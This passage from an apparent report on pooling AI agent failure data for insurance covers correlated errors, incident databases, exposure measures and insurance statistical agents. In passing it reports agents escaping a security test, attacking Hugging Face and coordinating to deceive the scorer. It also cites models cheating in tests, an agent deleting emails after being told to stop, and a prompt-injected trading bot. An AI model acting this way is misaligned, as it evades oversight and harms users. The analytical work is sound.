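For n independent developers it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent developers:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten developers provide as much information as 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent developers. A hundred would provide as much as 1.98, and adding more could never raise this above 2.

A pool of this kind can still be useful to its members. If all ten firms use the same model version, their combined record is good evidence about that version, and an eleventh firm that adopts it can rely on their average. But the record provides little evidence about another provider's model or the next version, because the ten firms have in effect tried only one model.

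Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)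 found even more agreement among 15 models, which chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These percentages are not values of ρ for a pool. The models in each study answered identical questions, whereas developers' agents do different work for different customers, which should make their failures less correlated. Failures at firms that share a model could be more correlated than those in these studies. No study has measured the correlation for serious agent failures, so the 0.5 is only an illustration.

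Agents from one developer can also fail together. Faisal describes a July 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Counting this as 1,200 independent failures would greatly overstate how much the episode reveals about the failure rate.

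For an insurer, shared causes also limit the benefit of having many customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* considers a shared fault, such as a bad model update, that occurs with probability q. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)²

Suppose the average loss per customer is $1,000 in a normal year and $50,000 in a year with a shared fault, and each year has a 1% chance of a shared fault. The expected loss per customer is $1,490, but the standard deviation of the average loss is about $4,900 however many customers the insurer has. Ten years of pooled data would have a 90% chance of including no year with a shared fault, in which case the estimated expected loss would be only $1,000.

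### What the remedies cost in data

Developers could make their records more comparable by agreeing on definitions and running the same tests. To correct for unequal detection, each developer could plant artificial failures in its logs and see how many its monitors find. If developer B planted 200 and found 50, its detection rate would be about 25%, give or take 6 percentage points. Its 10 recorded failures would then suggest about 40 real ones. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

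A new definition makes old counts unusable unless developers can reclassify past events, which they could do with the logs that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep for investigators. Tests shared across developers also need many runs. Halving the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 would take about four times as many runs, preferably in new scenarios. The tests also have to stay secret to remain useful, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

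Another remedy is to arrange the data in a hierarchy of developer, model family and version. Each level's estimate starts from the estimate for the level above, and the developer's starts from the group mean. Suppose the group mean is 10 failures per million tasks, and a developer with a single model family has averaged 4 per million over its earlier versions. If that record has a credibility factor of 0.6, the starting estimate for a new version is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 per million. If failure rates within the family have a standard deviation of 4 per million across versions, the credibility constant is 400,000 tasks. After 50,000 tasks without a failure, the new version's own record gets a weight of 0.11, and its estimate falls to 5.7 per million.

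A firm that builds agents on another company's model belongs in two hierarchies, its own and the provider's. Pooled data can separate the firm's effect on failure rates from the provider's only if some firms switch models or several firms use the same one.

The hierarchy requires exposure data for each version, which Waymo's crash records lacked. It also divides the failures into smaller groups. If sixty firms with 3 million tasks in total used twelve model versions equally, each version would have 250,000 tasks. At one failure per million tasks, the expected number of failures per version would be 0.25, far too few to measure how versions differ. Analysts would have to estimate the variation between versions from more common failures or from tests, and assume that it is similar for rare ones.

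Adjusting for measured differences could help small developers more than their own records do. In the earlier example, using the small developer's own record reduced the typical error in its estimated failure rate only from 8 to 7 per million. Suppose test scores, the type of work and the agent's permissions together explained three-quarters of the variance between developers. The remaining standard deviation between developers would fall from 8 to 4 per million, and the small developer's typical error would fall from 7 to 3.8.

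But analysts would have to estimate how strongly each of these factors affects the failure rate. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten developers per factor, so three factors would require thirty developers, with enough failures among them to show a pattern. Six large companies would be too few, however many tasks they contributed.

### Does AI change too fast for past rates to be useful?

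Trout and colleagues argue that actuarial models will lag behind AI because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. In the public data they compare, an index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 56% a year, so a rate from one year would have overstated the next year's by a factor of about 2.25. Trout and colleagues also warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of events, and that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe.

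An actuary can correct for a steady trend, but sudden changes are harder to handle. Discounting old data deals with them only by using less of the record. Suppose a developer completes 10,000 tasks a day, releases a new version every four months, and halves the weight of its past data with each release. However long it continues, its record will never hold more information than three versions' worth of current data, or about 3.6 million tasks. At one failure per million tasks, that is 3.6 failures, and estimating the rate to within 50% takes 15. Five such developers together would have enough if their failures were independent, so faster change makes a pool more necessary, although it also makes the pool harder to run.

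Past rates still have some use, since OpenAI's old rates predicted fairly common misbehaviour in its new models about as well as replay did. But the change from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon suggests that some new models differ much more from their predecessors.

Trout and colleagues propose supplementing old records with current evaluations, which developers can run before a new model has a record. For example, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. If an agent using the older model had failed 10 times per million real tasks, an actuary might scale that down to 2.9 for the newer one. Given the interval for the newer model's score alone, the estimate could be anywhere between 0.9 and 5.5. The calculation also assumes that real failures fall in proportion to cheating in tests. If training had only taught the newer model to do well in tests, its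 true rate could still be 10.

New deployment data would eventually show which rate is correct. In a million tasks, an agent would average about 3 failures at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. Twenty firms using the new model could run that many tasks with 50,000 each. If the failures were ten times rarer, each firm would need 500,000 tasks, which would take 500 days at 1,000 tasks a day. The model would probably be obsolete by then.

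## Can failure rates be computed from existing AI incident databases?

Several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, but failure rates cannot be computed from them alone. The databases don't record how much people use each system, and they capture an unknown share of all failures because their contents depend on what journalists cover and what editors have time to process. If both usage and the share of failures captured were known, an actuary could estimate failure rates without asking developers for their records.

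### The main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor started in 2018, collects news reports about harm from AI. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Each incident has a date, a description and fields for the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people harmed. Many incidents have several reports. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the number of reports as of May 2026.

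The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, which yield about 1,000 AI-related events. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then add details such as country, industry and severity. The OECD gives two figures for the resulting number of incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and about 30 a day, which differ by some 7,000 entries a year. It also warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to appear as a separate event.

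AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. It accepts disputes as well as incidents, such as the dispute over OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, and these have no obvious failure rate. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared AIAAIC with AIID and found only six matching fields: the ID, headline, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC also recorded the country, sector and technology, while only AIID recorded who was harmed.

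The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model classifies 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of risk and severity.

| Database | Run by | How events enter | Size | Names the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Public submissions, checked by editors | Numbered up to 1,618 (July 2026) | Yes, if known |
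| OECD monitor | OECD expert group | Automatic news search | 10 or 30 new entries a day | Not among the fields the OECD lists |
| AIAAIC | Independent project | Public submissions, checked before publication | 905 (May 2024) | Yes, if known |
| MIT tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Copied from AIID | 1,600 | Yes, if known |

Adding these totals would count many events more than once. The MIT tracker duplicates AIID, and Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents.

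The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers* reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of incidents. The share may be lower for agents, because Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes, which anonymous people can make with free software. But AIID counts anyone who produced part of a system as a developer. If an invoice agent built on another company's model makes an unauthorised payment, the entry could name either company or both. AIID also has no separate field for the model version.

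Severity is also hard to classify consistently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated 10 incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is small, but it suggests that a count of "serious" incidents would depend heavily on who rated them.

### Why a count can't replace a rate

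Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of AI-related incidents in AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. This could easily give the impression that AI was becoming more dangerous. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains why it needn't be. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using them more, detecting failures better or reporting more of them. More press coverage would have the same effect. The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

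reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

In the made-up example below, four different changes each double the number of reports.

| Situation | Tasks (million) | Failures per million | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Agents fail more often | 100 | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| People use agents more | 200 | 10 | 10% | 200 |
| Better detection or more press coverage | 100 | 10 | 20% | 200 |
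| Safer agents, much more use | 400 | 5 | 10% | 200 |

An insurer that charges per task should double its price if agents fail twice as often, and halve it if they fail half as often. The insurer can't tell from the number of reports which change to make.

The share reported also depends on what the editors look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 incidents added to AIID from May to July 2026, up 36% from Atherton's count of 109 for the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, AIID's lead editor, searched for earlier cases after noticing reports about manipulated election videos there. Without those 15, the increase would have been 22%. Some of the other additions were years old, including a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

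One entry can also stand for thousands of failures. AIID has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2 entries described one case each, but the 12 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because three were composites covering many users. Entries grew sixfold and estimated cases at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure shows how much the failure rate changed.

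### Which unit of exposure?

Even with full access to a developer's logs, an analyst would have to choose what to count as exposure. Santoro discusses this problem for AI in hospitals, where the exposure could be every model output, every clinical decision a model informed, or every patient visit during which a model was running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same number of harmed patients would produce very different rates depending on which unit the analyst chose. The number of customers doesn't show how often AI is used, either. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

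For agents, the main options for the denominator of a failure rate are outputs (each message or action), tasks, sessions and users. Suppose a coding agent and an invoice agent each fail 10 times in a month. The coding agent has 10,000 users and produces about 200 outputs per task. The invoice agent has 5,000 users, who give it far more tasks, but it produces only about five outputs per task.

| Unit | Coding agent: exposure | Failures per million | Invoice agent: exposure | Failures per million |
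|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 20 million | 0.5 | 5 million | 2 |
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100 | 1 million | 10 |
| Sessions | 50,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Users | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The coding agent looks four times safer than the invoice agent per output and twice as safe per user, but the invoice agent looks ten times safer per task and twice as safe per session. If developers contributing to a pool could each choose their own unit, they would have an incentive to pick the most flattering one.

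Tasks are probably the best default denominator, since customers set them and an insurer can price them. But agents' tasks are getting longer. If the coding agent's tasks doubled to 400 outputs each and the failure rate per output stayed the same, its failure rate would rise from 100 to 200 per million tasks. Developers could avoid confusion by reporting the number of actions as well as tasks.

Specific kinds of failure need more specific denominators. Unauthorised payments, for instance, are best measured per payment an agent attempts, and harm that builds up over many conversations with the same person is better measured per user.

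### A test against mandatory crash reports

Autonomous driving is one of the few areas where an incident database can be checked against better data. The federal crash reports behind the Waymo example don't include miles driven, but California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report their collisions and annual mileage.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used this to test an approach from epidemiology. Health agencies often have to respond to an epidemic before they have reliable case numbers, so they judge which phase it is in. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for AI incidents:

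- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion and unmitigated
- endemic and unmitigated
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

They assigned each month to a phase according to how high the incident series was and whether it was rising, once using AIID and once using California's collision reports. Over 85 months, the two sources gave the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore

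(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The sources could not agree in 46 of the months, because AIID had no vehicle incidents in those months and California's reports never produced the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, and about 8 matches would be expected by chance. Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it to only 0.20, which is not statistically significant.

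The two sources disagree partly because they cover different events. AIID includes Tesla crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising, and some incidents outside California. It also never recorded more than four vehicle incidents in a month, so chance alone could move a month from one phase to another. But anyone inferring the risk of AI agents from news reports would face the same difficulties, and would have no official data with which to find their errors.

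Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in AIID stayed roughly flat, but incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that wider deployment, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. They may be right, but the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

They argue that human experts can make better use of the database than an algorithm can. To demonstrate this, they identified three turning points from AIID's reports: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. The same researchers had also analysed the state's data, so the test wasn't blind. The turning points also concern how many driverless cars were on the road, so they give little information about how often each car crashed.

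Abraham and colleagues then applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents. They used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate exposure, and Google searches to adjust for public interest. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they varied the settings, but there are no official figures to check it against. The popularity of a software project is also a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make with it.

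### Measuring trends instead of rates

A trend is easier to estimate than a rate because some errors cancel out. If a database captures 1% of failures in both 2024 and 2025, the percentage growth in its count is correct even though the count is 100 times too low. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods and compare their growth. They classify a problem as "escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per unit is rising, and "receding" if both are falling.

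The comparison needs four estimates, and their errors compound. Suppose harm doubles while exposure triples, so harm per unit of exposure falls by a third. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of four. The true change could be anything from an 83% fall to a 2.7-fold rise. Mengesha and colleagues label such cases "unclassifiable". They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100, which seems wise for most agent failures at present.

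Trout and colleagues made a similar comparison. They used public data to build one index of AI usage and another of AI incidents, and found that usage is growing much faster than incidents.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents involving generative AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content moderation and child-safety reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
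| Lawsuits over generative AI | Tokens (pieces of text) that models process |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

They divided each series by its 2023 value, where one existed, and averaged the results. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level. With any one series left out, the figure was between 11.2% and 30.9%. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 combinations with two series left out. In the exception, the incident index came entirely from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, which lack most of the data for 2023.

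These checks show that no single series is responsible for the decline. They can't detect a bias that affects several series at once, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that such biases may exist. For example, as AI failures become routine, journalists may cover fewer of them. If the share of incidents that the index captures had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, that would explain the entire decline.

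A large drop is plausible for the AI Incident Database (AIID). Atherton alone contributed 902 incidents, more than half the total, according to the database's *About* page. The database added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton, and 109 in the next three. Its small team could hardly keep up with usage that more than quadruples every year, however many failures there were.

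The company figures include harm that the companies prevented, and they rise when a company invests in detection. Trout and colleagues argue that counting prevented harm makes their estimate of the decline conservative. But each series is measured against its own starting value, so a constant overstatement cancels out, and the estimate is conservative only if the overstatement grew.

The trend also depends on how exposure is measured. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending on models fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. In the only comparison that uses a single company's data, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Tokens are an especially unreliable unit of exposure because models that reason at length can use far more of them for a slightly better answer.

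The index is reasonable evidence that recorded incidents are growing more slowly than usage, but weak evidence that AI is becoming safer. It also can't supply a group mean for a pool, because it only shows a fall to 19.6% of an unknown earlier rate. Trout and colleagues didn't try to estimate an absolute rate.

### Incompatible forms and reports that go nowhere

Combining more sources would capture more failures, but an analyst can't simply merge them because they collect and categorize reports differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, including those of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a security project. Some systems accept only security vulnerabilities, while others take any kind of incident or hazard. They also sort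 problems into different categories.

Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the person was using it. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Without those details, an analyst can't match a failure to the right exposure.

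Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. If a researcher reports a flaw to only one developer, the others may never learn of it. A researcher who wants to warn five developers may have to fill in five forms, and the same discovery may then look like five separate ones.

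In response, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI. Its single form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces a machine-readable report that the user can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the tool.

If many organisations adopt the tool, failure counts should become more complete and easier to compare, provided that analysts can recognise copies of the same report. The tool won't supply exposure data, because someone who sees an agent fail doesn't know how many other tasks it completed safely. Many reports will also describe flaws rather than failures. A report that a hidden instruction can make an agent leak passwords shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

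### What the databases can support

The public databases are most useful for deciding which failures to count. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes 11 entries on agents, cybersecurity and misuse. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta safety researcher, who had told it to stop. In another, a user reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Developers who pool their data could use such cases to test their definitions of failure. For example, the trading bot's transfer would not count under a definition that excludes failures caused by an adversary.

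Incident databases can also show changes in the mix of reported incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The falling share doesn't mean that systems became more robust. If a database had 100 robustness failures and 100 frauds one year, and 100 and 300 the next, the share of robustness failures would fall from 50% to 25% with no change in their number.

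The counts provide at best a lower limit on failure rates, and probably a very low one. A single large service that fails once per million tasks could have 300 failures in three months, while AIID's latest batch has 11 entries for all the world's agents.

The table lists what a database would have to record to produce usable rates.

| Field | Why a rate needs it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | Everyone must count the same events | Yes, but definitions differ |
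| Number of failures | One entry can cover thousands | Not as a standard field |
| Date of the failure | It must match the period of the exposure | Usually |
| Developer, model version and safeguards | Failure rates differ between versions and set-ups | Developer in about half of AIID's incidents, the rest rarely |
| Exposure for the same version and period | It is the denominator | No |
| Share of failures detected | It corrects for missed failures | No |

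Most of the missing information is in the logs of developers and deployers, who have contributed little so far. Richards and colleagues found that the companies involved had publicly responded to only 5.8% of new AIID incidents since editors began tracking responses in 2023. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years, companies and governments have not collected and shared their own incident data in the way he had hoped.

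Adding these fields to incident reports still wouldn't be enough, because a developer with no failures has no incident to report. Suppose ten developers complete a million tasks each, and two of them have a total of three failures. The failure rate across all ten is 0.3 per million. If only the two developers with failures submit data, the rate appears to be 1.5 per million, five times too high. To avoid this, every member of a pool would have to report its exposure at regular intervals, even when it had no failures.

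## How do insurance statistical agents obtain data and protect it?

State laws require American car insurers to report how many cars they cover and for how long, even in years when none of their customers makes a claim. Most insurers send these figures to a statistical agent that regulators designate, so the pool includes the exposure data that AI incident databases lack.

In the United States, the states regulate most insurance. Their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws and rules that each state can adopt or change. The main guide to the data system is NAIC's *Statistical Handbook of Data Available to Insurance Regulators* (2012). The handbook's details may change, since regulators were discussing comments on seven of its sections in mid-2026, according to an agenda of NAIC's *Statistical Data (C) Working Group*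 (2026).

### One claim, from crash to price

Suppose a driver in Ohio insures a car for all of 2024 and injures another motorist in July. The insurer records the policy's state, ZIP code, type of coverage and class of driver using codes from a statistical plan, which is the agent's instruction manual. One class is for cars that are driven a limited distance to work and have no male driver under 25. The insurer also reports the premium and the exposure, which is 12 car-months for this policy.

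The insurer labels the claim with matching codes and the year and type of loss. By March 2025, the insurer might have paid $4,000 and expect to pay another $16,000. It reports both amounts and updates them each year until March 2029, because injury claims can take years to settle.

The agent checks the submission, combines it with other insurers' data and sends the totals to the state regulator. Under the handbook, annual reports on car insurance are due 15 months after the year ends, so the 2024 figures would arrive around the end of March 2026. The regulator uses the totals to judge whether premiums are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

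The totals describe past claims, so they need adjusting before an insurer can use them to set future prices. An advisory organisation, a licensed body that analyses pooled data for insurers, often does this. The best known is the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is also a statistical agent. Suppose the pool contains 100,000 car-years of similar policies, with injury claims of $17.5 million so far, or $175 per car-year. If claims of this age usually grow by a fifth before insurers finish paying them, the estimate rises to $210. If inflation will add another 10% by the time the new policies are in force, it rises to $231, which is the loss cost per car-year.

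Each insurer then adds its own expenses and profit. An insurer that needs 30% of the premium for these would charge $231/0.7 = $330, and one that needs 25% would charge $308. An insurer whose own record justifies lowering the loss cost by 10% could charge $297 instead of $330. All three start from the same pooled loss cost but can still compete on price.

### Why insurers contribute

State laws generally require every licensed property and casualty insurer to report data, and regulators can fine a company that doesn't, or suspend or revoke its licence. Insurers in some states could send their records directly to the regulator, but few regulators have the equipment to process them.

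An insurer can usually choose between several designated agents. The choice affects how much work the insurer has to do, according to *The Role of Collective Pricing in Auto Insurance* (Eisenach, 1985), a staff study for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. ISO required insurers to report in a form consistent with its own detailed classification of drivers. Its rivals collected less detail and published data only for the categories that their members had in common. In 1977 ISO collected data on about 30% of insured cars, while a trade association, the National Association of Independent Insurers, collected data on just over half.

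That association's statistical department later became a separate company, Independent Statistical Service (ISS). By 2013 it served more than 400 insurers with over $110 billion in annual premiums, according to the Alaska Division of Insurance's *Report of Examination*. Insurance for workplace injuries has its own statistical agents, and the National Council on Compensation Insurance is the main one in most states.

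Data from different agents can be combined only if the definitions match, so the NAIC handbook sets a minimum list of items for every agent to collect. It also recommends that agents publish once they have processed 95% of their members' business, rather than wait for the rest. A model regulation lets companies with little business report in less detail, because chasing them for full data would cause delays that outweigh the benefit. An AI pool could let small developers do the same without much effect on its group mean, but it would then have less data for finding out whether their failure rates differ from those of large developers.

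Even in this mature system, insurers don't all count claims the same way. If one crash injures three people, some insurers record one claim and others record three. The handbook allows both methods, as long as the insurer tells its agent which one it uses. It encourages companies to switch to counting each injured person when they replace their computer systems. The inconsistency has little effect on loss costs, because the total payment is the same under both methods. It would matter much more in a pool of AI failure counts with no dollar amounts, where members could count an episode like the twenty visa applications as one failure or twenty.

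### How agents check the data

The handbook sets four main checks for insurance other than workers' compensation.

| Check | What the insurer must do |
|---|---|
| Control totals | Supply its own totals of records, claims, premiums and losses, which the submission has to match |
| Comparison with financial accounts | Explain differences of more than 1% or $10,000, whichever is greater |
| Missing or invalid codes | Correct them until they affect less than 5% of premiums and of losses, or less than $10,000 if that is greater |
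| Unusual patterns | Correct or explain any that the agent considers critical, such as claims with no matching exposure |

The comparison with financial accounts is especially useful because the insurer prepared those accounts for another purpose. An insurer hiding claims from the agent would also have to keep them out of its accounts or explain the gap. An AI pool could compare the number of tasks a developer reports with the usage it bills to customers. Failures are harder to check this way because most never lead to a payment.

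Agents must use judgement when searching for unusual patterns. An insurer that puts all its customers in one class may have made a programming error, or it may specialise in motorcycles. Stricter thresholds catch more errors but also make more insurers recheck correct data. The handbook tells agents to adjust the thresholds from year to year as they learn how many real errors each test finds.

An agent can exclude data that it doesn't trust. It must then tell the regulator which companies it excluded from the current report and the previous two, and indicate how much business each has. ISS also charges insurers fees for severely late submissions, too many resubmissions, and data that ISS has to correct itself. Insurers may not deliberately miscode data, but regulators are fairly lenient about honest mistakes. Under the handbook, regulators should look for signs that a company habitually neglects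 its data, and they can act on a single bad submission only if it shows flagrant and conscious disregard for the standards.

Errors still get through. The Alaska Division of Insurance report describes one in Pennsylvania's figures for medical payments coverage, where an insurer had recorded premiums and claims under different codes. NAIC staff noticed the problem and told ISS, which traced the insurer. To save time, they corrected the premium total in a spreadsheet instead of making the insurer resubmit everything. ISS then added automatic searches for losses without premiums and similar mismatches. An AI developer could easily make a similar mistake by recording tasks under one model version and failures under another, which would make the first version look too safe and the second too dangerous.

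Regulators also examine the agents. The Alaska report describes how consultants examined ISS for a group of states led by Illinois and Maine. They compared submissions from 13 insurers with the insurers' financial data and found no discrepancies. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a sample of 13 could easily miss a problem that affects one submission in ten. The consultants also found that ISS had no valid audit programme and no evidence that it tested software changes before using them. ISS accepted the findings and introduced an audit programme and a requirement to keep test results.

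### Who can see an insurer's records?

The agent sees each insurer's records separately. The regulator normally sees only totals, since none of the handbook's standard reports on private car insurance contains figures for a single insurer. But a state can request a special report that identifies companies, and agents must then convert their internal company numbers into the standard NAIC codes. Speaking for ISO, Thompson (2006) told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson* that insurers could not use ISO to see each other's data, and that ISO didn't publish individual companies' information.

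The legal protection is weaker than these practices suggest. The NAIC handbook takes no position on whether states must publish statistical reports or keep them confidential. That depends on each state's laws on data reporting, public records and trade secrets, and privacy laws may also apply if the records identify policyholders or people who made claims. The same kind of data from one insurer could therefore have different protection in each state where it operates.

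Insurers keep their original records, and the handbook generally requires them to hold past data for at least five years so that they can answer an agent's questions. The organisation that analyses the pooled data can have rights over its analysis, and contributing records doesn't entitle an insurer to use that analysis for free. Eisenach notes that ISO copyrighted its price filings and the circulars it sent to insurers to stop other companies from using them without paying, though he couldn't tell how well this worked.

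Confidentiality also depends on ordinary computer security. The examiners found that ISS had no regular, formal review of which employees could access which systems and did not scan its offices for unauthorised wireless connections. They judged that there were no significant problems overall, and ISS began monthly scans in May 2013 and planned yearly access reviews from 2014. But contributors had been sending ISS data since 1947 and had little way to discover such gaps themselves. An AI pool would need outside inspections from the start, because developers could refuse to join if they didn't trust its security.

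### From fixed prices to loss costs

Insurers originally pooled data as part of a system for fixing prices. In the early 20th century, rating bureaus collected claims data, calculated prices and enforced them. Some ran "stamping offices" that checked whether insurers followed the bureau's prices and policy terms. State governments often supported the arrangement, partly because they feared that insurers would compete by charging too little and then fail to pay claims.

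In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* that federal antitrust laws applied to insurance. The ruling put the whole system in doubt, including data sharing. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts the business of insurance from the antitrust laws to the extent that the states regulate it. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation.

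The Act gave states a reason to regulate insurance prices actively, because otherwise insurers could lose the exemption. By 1955, according to Eisenach, 44 states had adopted the main features of a model law that NAIC drafted. The model law let insurers set prices jointly through bureaus and required them to get the prices approved before using them. In practice, a bureau's price became the standard. An insurer that wanted to charge less had to ask the state for permission, and the bureau could oppose the request.

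States began to relax these rules in the late 1960s. In 1971, six bureaus and service organisations merged to form ISO. Unlike its predecessors, ISO didn't require members to follow its prices, but in many states it still published advisory rates, which were complete recommended prices. They included an allowance for expenses and usually a 5% profit margin, a figure dating from a 1921 NAIC report. Committees of insurers' representatives reviewed the prices before publication.

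Loss costs originated in Illinois, which let its law on insurance prices lapse in August 1971. The lapse apparently ended the antitrust exemption there until a new law took effect in June 1972. The new law allowed organisations to compile statistics but didn't mention joint price-setting, so ISO began to publish only the expected cost of claims, including the cost of handling them, and left each insurer to add its other expenses and profit. By the mid-1980s, ISO was using this method for car insurance in 26 states.

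Thompson writes that ISO stopped developing advisory rates altogether in 1989, though some accounts give 1990. ISO itself uses 1989, which is the better date for the decision, and 1990 probably reflects the time it took to replace the old rates. Thompson also mentions that the change to loss costs was still incomplete in the late 1980s.

The biggest dispute over ISO's role concerned insurance policies, not leaked data. In 1988, several state attorneys general sued ISO and a group of insurers and reinsurers, alleging that they had conspired to restrict coverage in standard business liability policies. The Supreme Court allowed claims to proceed in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), and the defendants settled in 1994. The Court noted that most of ISO's members couldn't afford to keep using a policy form if ISO stopped providing data and analysis for it. Whoever controlled the pool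 therefore had some control over what insurers could sell.

In 1994 ISO also stopped letting insurers decide which loss costs, rules and policy forms it would produce, and insurers gave up control of the organisation. ISO became a for-profit company in 1997. By 2006, insurers that held its shares could elect only three of its eleven directors, and ISO's lawyers attended meetings with insurers to prevent discussion of price levels.

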